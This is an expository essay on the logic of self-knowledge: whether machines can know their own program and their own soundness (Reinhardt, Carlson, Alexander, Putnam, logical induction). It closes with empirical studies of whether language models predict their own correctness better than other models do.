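A machine can know that it is factive if it doesn't know its own program. Alexander builds a simple example from axioms for K that include factivity but don't state that the machine knows it. The machine knows A if A follows from the axioms and is also true, with K read in this same way. The definition can refer to itself because whether K(A) is true depends only on the axioms and on A, which is a shorter sentence. All the axioms turn out to be true on this reading, so everything that follows from them is true as well. The machine therefore knows exactly the consequences of the axioms, and a program can list them. Factivity is one of those consequences, so the machine knows that it is factive.

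This machine knows that it is consistent. It knows that if it knew 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1, so it knows that it doesn't know 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem doesn't forbid this, because the theorem concerns a sentence about the code numbers of proofs, and the machine cannot get from K to a statement about any particular program. Benacerraf foresaw this when he wrote that people who don't know their own program can prove their consistency, "but not in an arithmetic way".

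Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that it is a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 using theorems about infinite ordinal numbers. Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful and that some program lists exactly what it knows, but Reinhardt's theorem implies that it can't know which program. Similarly, a raffle organiser knows before the draw that one of the tickets will win, but doesn't know which one.

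Koellner uses these results against Lucas and Penrose. He takes the assumptions about truth, proof and knowledge that their argument seems to need, and adds the assumption that the ideal human mind knows it is some machine. The combination is consistent, so their assumptions alone can't show that the mind isn't a machine. He thinks people may have proved that no machine can know which machine it is, and then wrongly concluded that no machine can do what we do.

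### Knowing exactly which program one is

Alexander, in *A machine that knows its own code* (2014), made the opposite choice. His machine knows its exact program and is truthful, but doesn't know that it is truthful. Leaving out some details about formulas with variables, he constructs it like this:

1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms S(n). It contains Peano arithmetic, the axioms of knowledge other than factivity, and, for every sentence A, the axiom "K(A) if and only if program n lists A". It also contains K(B) for each of its axioms B, so that the machine will know its own axioms.
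2. From n, one can calculate the number of a program that lists everything that follows from S(n).
3. For most choices of n, program n has nothing to do with S(n). Program 5 might print the prime numbers, for example, and then the axioms in S(5) about what program 5 lists would be false. But by the recursion theorem, there is some n for which program n lists exactly what follows from S(n).
4. Take that n, and let the machine know exactly what program n lists. The axioms that identify the machine with program n are now true.
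5. The remaining axioms are true as well, so everything that follows from them is true. The machine is therefore factive.

Unlike Alexander, the machine can't carry out step 5. If its designer added factivity to the axioms in S(n), the recursion theorem would still supply a suitable n, but by Reinhardt's theorem the axioms would be inconsistent. Program n would then list every sentence, including false ones such as "7 + 5 = 13".

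The machine that Alexander did build has its complete program, yet there is no sentence that it knows it doesn't know. It identifies what it knows with what program n lists, so Löb's theorem applies to it, and it knows "if I know A, then A" only for sentences A that it already knows. Suppose it knew that it will never list "7 + 5 = 13". It would then know, trivially, that if it lists that sentence, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem it would list the sentence. But it doesn't, because it lists only true sentences. So although the machine knows that 7 + 5 is not 13, it can't know that it will never list "7 + 5 = 13". The same reasoning applies to every other sentence missing from its list.

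Aldini and colleagues believe they have found a partial exception. They consider, in effect, a program that accepts the number x whenever the machine knows that program x accepts its own number. Given its own number, this program accepts exactly when the machine knows that it does. The machine therefore knows, for this one sentence, that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. They summarize this by saying that a machine that knows which universal program it is (a program that can run any other) knows its own factivity. That conclusion is much too broad to draw from one sentence. The sentence amounts to "the machine knows this sentence", which Alexander's machine already knows by Löb's theorem. A machine that already knows a sentence A can trivially deduce "if I know A, then A".

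### Machines that certify other machines

Alexander's 2013 dissertation examines what several machines can know about one another. Suppose an ordering places some machines below others, and a program can list which are below which. The ordering is *well-founded* if every descent through it eventually ends. Alexander reports that for any such well-founded ordering, there are machines that each know the exact program of every machine, including their own, and also know that the machines below them are factive.

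Suppose a group has two machines, Upper and Lower. Each knows both programs, and Upper also knows that Lower is factive. Lower can't know the true sentence D from Reinhardt's proof, but Upper knows it by following steps 1 to 3 of the proof. There is a sentence of the same kind that Upper can't know. Lower can't know that sentence either, because if it did, Upper could run Lower's program, find the sentence in the output, and accept it.

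This makes the separation of assessor and assessed precise. Upper and Lower can each have a complete description of the other, but only Upper, the assessor, can know that the other is factive, much as two formal systems can't prove each other consistent. If Lower also knew that Upper is factive, Upper could find out that Lower knows this by running Lower's program. Since Upper knows that Lower is factive, it would then know its own factivity as well as its own program, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out.

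Longer circles fail for the same reason. An endless sequence of machines is possible if it has a first machine and each machine certifies all the earlier ones, so that every machine is certified by a later one. The reverse, where each machine certifies all the later ones, is impossible if the machines also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

Alexander also describes an arrangement in which each machine knows that it and the machines below it are truthful (factive). It knows the exact programs of the machines below it, but it may know only that it and the remaining machines have programs, not which ones. An owner with two machines can therefore choose whether the upper one knows its own program or knows that it is truthful.

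These theorems don't give Upper a way to find out that Lower is factive. Knowledge in the thin sense requires only that Upper's list include the claim and that everything on the list be true, so Upper's designer can make the claim an axiom. If Lower's designer had made a mistake, the same axiom would be false and Upper would have no knowledge. K doesn't distinguish the engineer who proved the sum-checker correct from one who guessed that it was.

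### Gaifman's hidden program

Gaifman applied this kind of reasoning to human mathematicians in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*. He called a formal system *recognizably valid* if we can recognise that we ought to accept its theorems, because it faithfully represents our own mathematical reasoning or derives from systems that do. Such a system can't contain all our mathematical reasoning, because once we recognise it as ours we infer that it is consistent, which the system can't prove. But there may be a system, T*, that contains all our mathematical reasoning and isn't recognizably valid.

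Gaifman argues that if T* exists, people could never understand it well enough to see that it is correct, as they can with the method of adding in columns, even if they had unlimited time and memory. He compares this with Spinoza's view that people feel free because they can't grasp what determines them. Someone can recognise this in general, as Spinoza did, without knowing in detail how they are determined.

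Gaifman also says that we would be machines unable to recognise that we are machines, and that we could never know how our program works. Both claims go beyond what the argument establishes. Carlson's machine knows that it is a machine, and Alexander's knows exactly which program it is. Gaifman rules out a position like that of Alexander's machine by relying on mathematicians' trust in their own reasoning. They take its consistency for granted and use that assumption when they reason, rejecting any hypothesis they find would make the whole system inconsistent. Mathematicians do behave this way, but one who came across the text of T* and became convinced that it accurately transcribed human reasoning might begin to wonder whether human reasoning was consistent. Gödel's wording, which Koellner quotes from Hao Wang's record of his conversations with Gödel, allows for this: if a machine is equivalent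 to our mathematical intuition, either we don't know its exact specification or we don't know that it works correctly.

Gaifman imagines two ways we might become convinced that a program matches our reasoning and is consistent. In one, a superior being vouches for a program with millions of instructions. In the other, we have somehow obtained a program that has proved every major theorem we know, and nobody has found an error in the output checked so far. He argues that such a belief wouldn't come from mathematical reasoning, so it doesn't count against the claim that T* contains all our mathematical reasoning.

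That answer is correct, and it makes the limit much less dramatic, because the limit applies only to what people can prove. Most people who know that Fermat's last theorem is true have taken somebody's word for it. If the superior being is reliable, people could take its word that T* is right, and they would know that too.

Reinhardt's theorem is more general, since K can include knowledge from any source. Suppose a machine that accepts testimony receives the message "You are program e, and everything program e lists is true". If it accepts the message, it can derive the sentence D, which program e doesn't list, so it is no longer program e. The message may have been true of the earlier machine, which the later machine now certifies, as Upper certifies Lower. An informant might use the recursion theorem to name the program that the machine will be after accepting the message. But then the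 machine would know its current program, and by Reinhardt's theorem it couldn't also be factive and know that it is. If it accepted the whole message, some of what it accepted would be false.

Gaifman's conclusion also depends on an idealisation. The theorems of T* are supposed to be everything that humans could prove if they never tired, forgot or ran out of time. Benacerraf mentions someone who spends a whole life proving theorems and proves only seventeen. A program that prints those seventeen theorems and stops would match everything that person ever proved, and the person could check the list and know that it was all right. The program is hidden from the person only when it must also produce what they could have gone on to prove.

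It isn't clear that this question has an answer. Mathematicians make mistakes, and if an everlasting mathematician made them too, T* would contain contradictions and prove everything. Somebody has to decide which of a brain's habits are reasoning and which are mistakes, just as somebody had to decide whether the melting wire in Kripke's machine was a fault. Gaifman lets T* cover a whole community by treating mathematicians who exchange proofs as parts of one large program. But some of them accept axioms that others reject, and a program that combined everything they accept might contradict itself. Koellner grants such idealisations for the sake of argument, but doubts the terms of the debate. The idealisations are easier to accept for a theorem-proving program, because its rules determine what it would prove if its owner kept adding memory.

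## Judgements that fall short of proof

Gaifman's argument limits only what people can prove about themselves, and people reach most of their judgements without proof. A doctor who thinks that a rash is probably measles relies on evidence, and a machine could do the same. If it attaches a probability to each judgement, it can vouch for its reliability more modestly than by proving that it is never wrong.

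A reasoner is *calibrated* if the verdicts it calls 90% likely are right about 90% of the time, and so on for every other percentage. The sum-checker with the stuck carry cell correctly judges 1,810 of the 1,900 statements that add two single digits, which is 95%. If its owner makes it print "95% sure" after every verdict, it is calibrated over that list, though it still drops every carry. But its TRUE verdicts are much less reliable than its FALSE ones, with 55 of 100 correct compared with 1,755 of 1,800. Printing "55% sure" after TRUE and "97.5% sure" after FALSE would also be calibrated, and much more useful. Either way, the owner gets the figures by comparing verdicts with a trusted list, so the standard of correctness still comes from outside the machine.

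Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proof. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had once defended the view that minds are like programs, argued that a reasoner doesn't escape them by settling for good evidence instead.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1985), in *Reflexive reflections*, considered a program P that describes all justified human reasoning, including induction from experience as well as proof. Given a sentence and a body of evidence, P determines whether the evidence justifies accepting the sentence. Evidence can have code numbers just as sentences do, so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to this:

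C: There is no evidence on which P accepts C.

If P gives probabilities instead of accepting sentences, we can replace "accepts" with "gives a probability above one half to". Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, sets out the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose P accepts C on some evidence. Then C is false, and P has told us to accept a mathematical falsehood.
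2. Suppose P accepts "not C". If "not C" is true, P also accepts C on some evidence, and step 1 applies. If "not C" is false, P has again told us to accept a falsehood.
3. So any verdict on C would lead P into mathematical error. Putnam therefore laid down a condition: we are justified in adopting P as an account of our reasoning only if we are justified in believing that P gives no verdict on C.
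4. Suppose we are justified in adopting P. By the condition, we are justified in believing that P gives no verdict on C. But then P never accepts C, which is what C states, so we are justified in believing C.
5. P describes all our justified reasoning, so P accepts C on the evidence we have. That is a verdict on C, and by step 1 it is wrong.

Putnam concluded that we could never be justified in accepting P as a correct and complete account of ourselves, even if it was one. His argument is related to the knower paradox, but uses "justified" in place of "known". Unlike Lucas, Putnam didn't claim that people can do anything a machine can't, and his argument doesn't depend on P being short enough for anyone to read. It also rules out the escape that Gaifman's argument left open. If we came to trust P because it had a long record of success, or because a superior being vouched for it, that would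 be evidence too, and P is supposed to cover our reasoning from all kinds of evidence.

### Buechner's objections

Buechner doubts that arithmetic can express words like "evidence" and "justified". If it can't, the diagonal lemma doesn't apply to them and there is no sentence C. He anticipates the objection that no science of the mind could then describe justification either, and answers that a notion may be formalisable without being expressible in arithmetic.

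This objection seems weak. C mentions only what P accepts, and P is a program, so arithmetic can express C. The word "justified" appears in the supposition that P accepts exactly what we are justified in accepting, which is the claim Putnam was testing. Someone who thinks no program could match our justified reasoning can reject that supposition, but they then accept Putnam's conclusion.

A second objection is that the argument undermines itself if it covers every method of inquiry. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) summarise this objection in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, a review of the book in which Buechner first made his case. If Gödel's theorems apply to all our methods, we can't establish that any of them is consistent. Putnam's argument uses some of those methods, so we would have no reason to trust it. Buechner concludes that some methods must be exempt from the theorems,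 and that people and machines could both use these to show that P is consistent.

But we can have reason to use a method even if we can't establish that it is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and mathematicians are still justified in believing what they prove with it. If we had to justify every method before using it, we could never use any, as Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows. Putnam's argument would undermine itself only if it implied that we should stop reasoning as P describes, but it implies only that we can't justifiably accept a certain description of how we reason.

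Buechner's best objection is that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof, and no other science has to prove its theories with mathematical certainty. A psychologist who found the program behind human reasoning would support it with experiments. This is a good answer to arguments about proof, including Putnam's in *Representation and Reality* (1988), which concerned only our ability to prove theorems. It doesn't immediately answer the argument about C, because P also describes how the psychologist reasons from experiments.

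It does challenge step 3, though, where Putnam assumed that a correct account of justified reasoning would never lead us to accept a mathematical falsehood. This is reasonable for proof but not for induction. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. Someone who had checked all forty cases, and knew nothing else about the formula, might be justified in expecting another prime at n = 40, but the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If P describes inductive reasoning correctly, it should sometimes accept falsehoods, since people can be justified in accepting them.

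Suppose that P accepts C on Monday's evidence. On Tuesday the evidence includes a record of what P did on Monday, which shows that C is false, and P accepts "not C". P has corrected a mistake, which involves no contradiction, and Tuesday's verdict is true.

Putnam could reply that C differs from the formula for primes, because someone who has adopted P can see in advance that accepting C would make it false. He would be right, so that person shouldn't accept C. But they can avoid accepting it by leaving open whether P will ever produce a verdict on it. They then believe that P describes how they reason without believing that P is free of mathematical error. This resembles the position of Alexander's machine, which knows its own program but doesn't know that everything the program lists is true. So Putnam's argument shows that we couldn't be justified both in accepting a complete description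 of our reasoning and in believing that it never leads us wrong about C, but not that we could never justifiably accept such a description.

### Evidence that a system is consistent

Buechner takes his main idea from the logician Georg Kreisel, who asked in 1972 whether there could be non-mathematical evidence that a formal system is sound. Gödel's second theorem does not rule out such evidence, because it concerns only what follows from a system's axioms.

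One kind of evidence for the standard axioms would be experience, since mathematicians have derived an enormous number of theorems from them without meeting a contradiction. Kreisel called this appeal to experience a sham. We have hardly any practice in establishing soundness by induction, so we don't know which statistical principles to use. Such principles would also have to show that the evidence supports the whole system, not just the part that people have used. This is a serious difficulty because mathematicians don't pick derivations at random. They look for manageable proofs of interesting theorems, and a contradiction might turn up only in a very long, uninteresting derivation.

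Kreisel also thought that experience isn't why people trust these systems. He thought that confidence in *Principia Mathematica*, which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead published between 1910 and 1913, came from reflecting on what its terms were meant to mean. He preferred a second kind of evidence, an abstract philosophical interpretation that would make sense of the axioms. Buechner says he isn't sure what Kreisel had in mind.

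Reflecting on meaning is close to the usual argument for soundness. Turning that argument into a formal proof requires a stronger system, but we can also treat it as a good reason short of proof and combine it with the record of success. A machine could do this too. Buechner suggests that no program may be able to reflect on meaning, which would separate people from machines, but he says somebody would have to show this.

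Evidence of this kind can justify the belief that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But it concerns one system, and the reasoner who weighs it also relies on other methods. Putnam's sentence would still be a problem for a certificate that covered all of a reasoner's methods at once.

### Reasoning that can be revised

New evidence can overturn a conclusion that rests on evidence, but a proof in a formal system remains a proof. McCarthy (2018), in *Normativity and Mechanism*, argues that this difference changes what it would mean for a program to capture someone's mathematical reasoning. He starts from Gödel's 1951 lecture, which allowed that people could know with "empirical certainty" that a program for their mathematics is correct. Gödel also thought that mathematicians might adopt new axioms on inductive grounds, as physicists adopt laws. Mathematicians may later have to abandon an axiom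 adopted this way.

McCarthy represents a reasoner's position at any time as a finite list of accepted sentences. A rule determines which positions the reasoner may move to next, and a move can add or withdraw sentences. The reasoner accepts a sentence *for good* if no permitted series of later moves would remove it.

A machine that can revise its judgements can avoid part of the limit set by Gödel's theorem. Suppose it accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent and will withdraw this if it ever finds a derivation of 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the machine is right and never withdraws the statement. It can treat every statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" in the same way, gradually accepting more of them and withdrawing any for which it finds a number that fails. It will eventually accept every true statement of this form for good and none of the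 false ones. At any moment, however, it also accepts false ones that it hasn't yet refuted, and it can't tell which they are.

It is harder to deal with statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)", where F is a mechanical test. An example is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If the machine has searched for a long time above some number and found no such pair, there may be none, or the next pair may be further on. McCarthy proves that no consistent reasoner with a little arithmetic can satisfy all of these conditions:

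- A program can determine which moves the rule permits.
- From any two positions, permitted moves lead to some common position.
- The reasoner can come to accept, for good, every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that F(x, y)".

This is because, given the second condition, the reasoner can accept a sentence for good exactly when *there is* a position such that *every* position reachable from it keeps the sentence. A definition of that form can't pick out all the truths with the reverse form, "for every" followed by "there is".

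The second condition means that people who reason well from different starting points can always still reach agreement. McCarthy's example is a dispute in set theory. One tradition adds axioms under which ever larger infinite sets exist, while another adds an axiom that allows only sets that can be built up in a certain orderly way. The two extensions contradict each other, but he thinks neither side regards the other's as irrational. The third condition is supposed to follow from ordinary induction, since for each x a calculation will find the y, and a sensible reasoner generalises after enough successes.

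Putnam read the chapter in December 2015, a few months before he died. His reply appears in *Hilary Putnam on Logic and Mathematics* (Hellman and Cook, 2018), a volume edited in his honour. He ends it by asking how far the result vindicates Penrose. McCarthy answered that it hardly does. He keeps the first condition, so a program can still describe the reasoner, and gives up one of the other two.

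This seems the right answer, and the third condition is the easier one to give up. It requires the reasoner to accept every true statement of this form, however strange. People who generalise from successful cases accept many true statements but also some false ones, and for this kind of statement a calculation may never expose the mistake. Nobody has shown that human mathematicians meet the third condition, so a machine that fails to meet it isn't thereby inferior to them.

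### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Putnam's remark about replacing "accepts" with "gives a probability above one half to" suggests that probabilities lead to the same paradoxes as truth and knowledge, and they do if the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a small loss of precision avoids the contradiction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

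Their system assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that contains arithmetic and a symbol P, where P(⌜A⌝) stands for the system's own probability for A. The probabilities are *coherent*, which means that they respect logic. The axioms get probability 1, for instance, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". To be *certain* of a sentence is to give it probability 1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence like the liar:

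H: My probability for H is below one half.

Suppose first that the system is certain of the exact value of each of its probabilities. Then it cannot consistently assign any probability to H, the claim that its probability for H is below one half. If it assigns a value below one half, such as 0.3, it is certain that it has done so, so it is certain of H and the probability must be 1. If it assigns one half or more, it is certain that H is false, so the probability must be 0.

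The 2013 result uses a weaker principle, for any fractions a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then the system is certain that a < P(⌜A⌝) < b.

The system can therefore locate each of its probabilities as precisely as anyone asks, but never has to name the exact value. Applied to H, the principle gives three cases:

1. If the probability of H is below one half, some fraction lies between the two. The system is then certain that the probability is less than that fraction, and so certain of H. The probability is therefore 1, which is a contradiction.
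2. If the probability is above one half, the system is in the same way certain that H is false. The probability is therefore 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If the probability is exactly one half, the system is certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. Every such interval includes numbers on both sides of one half, so none of this settles whether H is true. The system can give probability one half to H without contradiction.

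Christiano and his colleagues proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities obeys the principle for every sentence at once. Their proof does not show how to calculate these probabilities, and no program could calculate them, even roughly. Such a program could separate the sentences provable in arithmetic from those refutable in it, which is known to be impossible.

The system avoids the contradiction in Tarski's theorem by having slightly less information about itself than an outsider has. We can see that H is false, because the system gives it a probability of exactly one half and H is true only if that probability is below one half. The system itself still gives H a probability of one half, however long it reasons.

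A similar sentence shows that the system can also be certain of something false:

J: My probability for J is below 1.

If the probability of J were below 1, the principle would make the system certain of this, and therefore certain of J, which is a contradiction. So the probability of J is 1, which means the system is wrongly certain that this probability is below 1. The error is smaller than any fraction you could name, so it would never matter in a bet, but it matters for certification. If the system were certain that its own probabilities are coherent and obey the principle, it could follow the same reasoning and become certain that its probability for J is exactly 1. It would also be certain that this probability is below 1, so it would no longer be coherent. The principle is therefore true of the system, but the system can't be certain of that.

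### Trusting later estimates

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them from day to day. It works like a market in which a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The program's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A theorem prover runs in the background and slowly adds to the list of proved sentences. The traders are programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A *logical inductor* is any series of prices that no such trader can exploit to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

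This requirement leads to good estimates. Suppose there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π. If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for one n after another, a trader could sell a share each time and grow rich, since only about one digit in ten is a 7. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents. The result for liar-like sentences is much the same as before. Consider, for each day, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The prices of these sentences approach 50 cents, because if they stayed clearly below it, the sentences would be true and a trader could profit by buying them, and if they stayed clearly above it, the sentences would be false and a trader could profit by selling them.

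A logical inductor also has a property called *self-trust*. If it supposes that its estimate for a sentence will later be above 70%, its current estimate under that supposition is at least about 70%. This can't hold exactly, as another self-referring sentence shows: "On day 1,000, my estimate for this sentence will be below one half." If the later estimate is one half or more, the sentence is false, so today's estimate under that supposition should be 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that self-trust therefore gives the reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The supposition counts fully when the later estimate is clearly above the threshold, and only partly when it is just above.

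Self-trust resembles the general reflection principle, and Löb's theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove that principle about itself. Self-trust also covers conclusions drawn from patterns as well as from proofs. However, it requires the blurring, and its "at least about" becomes accurate only as the days go by.

The inductor's probabilities for consistency claims show the same mixture of confidence and doubt. Suppose its theorem prover uses Peano arithmetic. The inductor comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of up to a million symbols ends in a contradiction, and it does the same for bounds that grow as quickly as any program can make them. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor's probability that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction settles strictly between 0 and 1.

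A logical inductor that runs for ever without meeting a contradiction in Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that there isn't one. The prover can never refute "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", because by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove the opposite. If the price of a share in that sentence kept falling towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on, halving the price each time. The trader would spend no more than a dollar and end up with an unlimited number of shares, each of which might still pay a dollar as far as the prover has shown. The requirement on prices rules this out, so the price can't approach zero.

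Trust in one's later estimates is much weaker than a certificate that they are right. Garrabrant and colleagues' results about self-trust all concern the long run, and they say the known bounds on how long convergence takes are poor. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one even if all its probabilities are set to 0 on the 23rd day. So an owner can't use the theorems to judge whether a particular day's estimate is any good. The theorems apply to a language model that prints percentages only if someone shows that it meets the requirement on prices. Otherwise, its calibration has to be measured.

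Even in the long run, whether a logical inductor's self-trust is justified depends on the axioms its theorem prover uses. Suppose these are the axioms of Peano arithmetic together with the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so are these axioms, and there is a logical inductor for them. It will give a probability approaching 1 to the claim that there is a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and it will trust its later estimates of that claim as much as it trusts its other later estimates. As the prover checks more proofs without finding one of 0 = 1, the inductor will conclude that such a proof must be longer than those checked so far.

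## Whether language models judge their own correctness better than outsiders do

Suppose a language model answers a history question and adds that it is "80% sure". Its owner can compare a few thousand such answers with an answer key to find out how far to trust the percentages. But the comparison doesn't reveal how the model arrives at them. The model might be using information in its own activations, or it might just recognise that the question is easy, which another model could do equally well.

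People seem to know some things about themselves that nobody else can observe, such as whether they have a headache. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. A machine has privileged access if it has information about itself that is unavailable to an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs. To test for it, we can give two models the same question and ask both whether the first will answer correctly. If the first model has privileged access to its own correctness, its predictions should be more accurate than the second model's.

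### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage. Another is to show the model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is right, and measure the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word. A third uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. To train one, an engineer runs the model on thousands of questions, saves the activations, and marks each answer right or wrong. The probe is often a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen so that the sum tends to be high when the answer is right.

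*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right. Later researchers often call the second method P(True), the name used in this paper. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would know the answer. A model wouldn't need privileged access to do either of these things if an outsider could do them just as well.

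Calibration is one of two separate qualities that a good confidence estimate needs. An estimate is calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The sum-checker with the stuck carry cell is calibrated if it prints "95% sure" after every verdict. The usual measure is the *calibration error*, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging, across the groups, the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right.

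The other quality is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The sum-checker that always prints "95% sure" has an AUC of 0.5. Printing "55% sure" after TRUE and "97.5% sure" after FALSE instead raises the AUC to about 0.73.

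A model that prints "2% sure" after every right answer and "1% sure" after every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but terrible calibration. Reading 2% as 100% and 1% as 0% fixes the calibration. Relabelling like this wouldn't help with a model that always prints the same percentage, because its right and wrong answers would still get the same score.

### Two models that predict each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran the test on two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The models answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and another language model graded the responses against the answer key. The researchers trained each model on about 10,000 graded examples to predict whether Qwen's answers were right, then did the same for Llama's answers. The predictor received only the question in one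 version of the test, and both the question and the response in the other.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy, question only | AUC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

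Accuracy here means the share of correct predictions. Given only the question, the two predictors are almost equally accurate about each target. This is weak evidence because Qwen gets 83.5% of the exam right and Llama gets 78.3%, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either predictor.

Given only the question, Qwen predicts its own success better than Llama does, by 0.031 AUC. But Qwen also predicts Llama's success slightly better than Llama does, by 0.006. If both models had useful privileged access, each should have predicted its own success better than the other did. Qwen may have a small advantage in judging itself, but the results show no consistent advantage across the two models.

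When the predictors can see the response, Qwen is much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen being able to answer more of the questions correctly. Qwen also has a higher AUC on Llama's answers than on its own. This may be because a model checking its own answers tends to repeat its mistakes, as the sum-checker did, whereas another model's mistakes are more likely to differ from the answers the checking model would have given.

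Training might have masked some access the models already had, so the researchers also tested five smaller models without any training. Again, the stronger models predicted best. Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.794 on its own answers and 0.844 on Mistral-7B's, while Mistral-7B had an AUC of only 0.633 on its own answers.

A record of past performance was more useful for predicting a model's correctness than being that model. Qwen3-8B reached an AUC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, itself included. The second version was trained on about eight times as many examples, but only about an eighth of them concerned its own answers. Models evidently find many of the same questions hard, and a predictor can learn which ones from any of them.

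This general predictor also shows why calibration and AUC need separate checks. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. The researchers then adjusted its percentages using marked answers from 5% of the TriviaQA examples, which reduced the error to 0.031.

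### How agreement can hide an advantage

Suppose Anna and Ben take a quiz of 100 questions and are both right or both wrong on 80 of them. Someone who knows only which questions Ben will get right can predict Anna's results with 80% accuracy by assuming they match his. If Anna has a private sense of what she remembers, it can make her predictions better than this person's only on the other 20 questions, where Ben's results are the opposite of hers.

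Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that something similar had kept earlier experiments from detecting privileged access. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion weights. They saved each model's activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. They trained one probe on a model's own activations to predict whether it would answer correctly, and others to predict the same thing from a different model's activations on the same question.

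Across all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over other models' activations in predicting its success. Gemma's activations predicted its success on factual questions slightly better than the other models' activations did, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success. This suggests that Gemma's activations represent questions well in general.

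Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The researchers therefore scored the probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes, because a probe trained only on those questions could learn to predict whether the other model was right and reverse that prediction.

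On factual questions, the probe on a model's own activations beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. On average, it closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUC and a perfect score. It had no advantage in mathematics.

On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations have a real but very small advantage over outside probes. Adding a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another possible outside source left the original three models with AUC gains of 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine gains were no longer statistically significant. The largest was Gemma's on TriviaQA, where the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own activations and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, for the best outside probe. These figures average over the layers of the network. Using the best layer for each probe instead raises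 Gemma's gain to 0.081. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the outside probes were ahead by 0.004 to 0.011.

Scoring only the disagreements may be unfair to the outside probe. If the probe has learnt to rely on signs that the other model will succeed, those signs will mislead it every time. It can only have learnt this if the other model's activations contain signs of that model's own success in particular. Any such unfairness would therefore be evidence that models carry some private information about what they will get right.

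The difference between facts and mathematics also makes sense. Whether a model can recall the year of a treaty depends on what it retained from training, which may differ between models. The difficulty of a calculation depends much more on the calculation itself than on the model. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was close to zero in the network's early layers and grew in the later ones, where Ashuach and colleagues think models retrieve facts.

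These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, who scored their predictors on all the questions, where such a small advantage would hardly show. They also measured something different. A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but an engineer extracts it using answers already marked right or wrong. The model itself may be unable to use that information when asked how sure it is.

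### Can a model tell its own temperature?

A model can also give a correct report about itself without privileged access. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much a program sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before picking the next piece of text. At 0, the program always picks the most likely piece. At high temperatures, it picks unlikely ones more often, and the text becomes stranger. The researchers Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a modest kind of introspection if the temperature had helped cause it.

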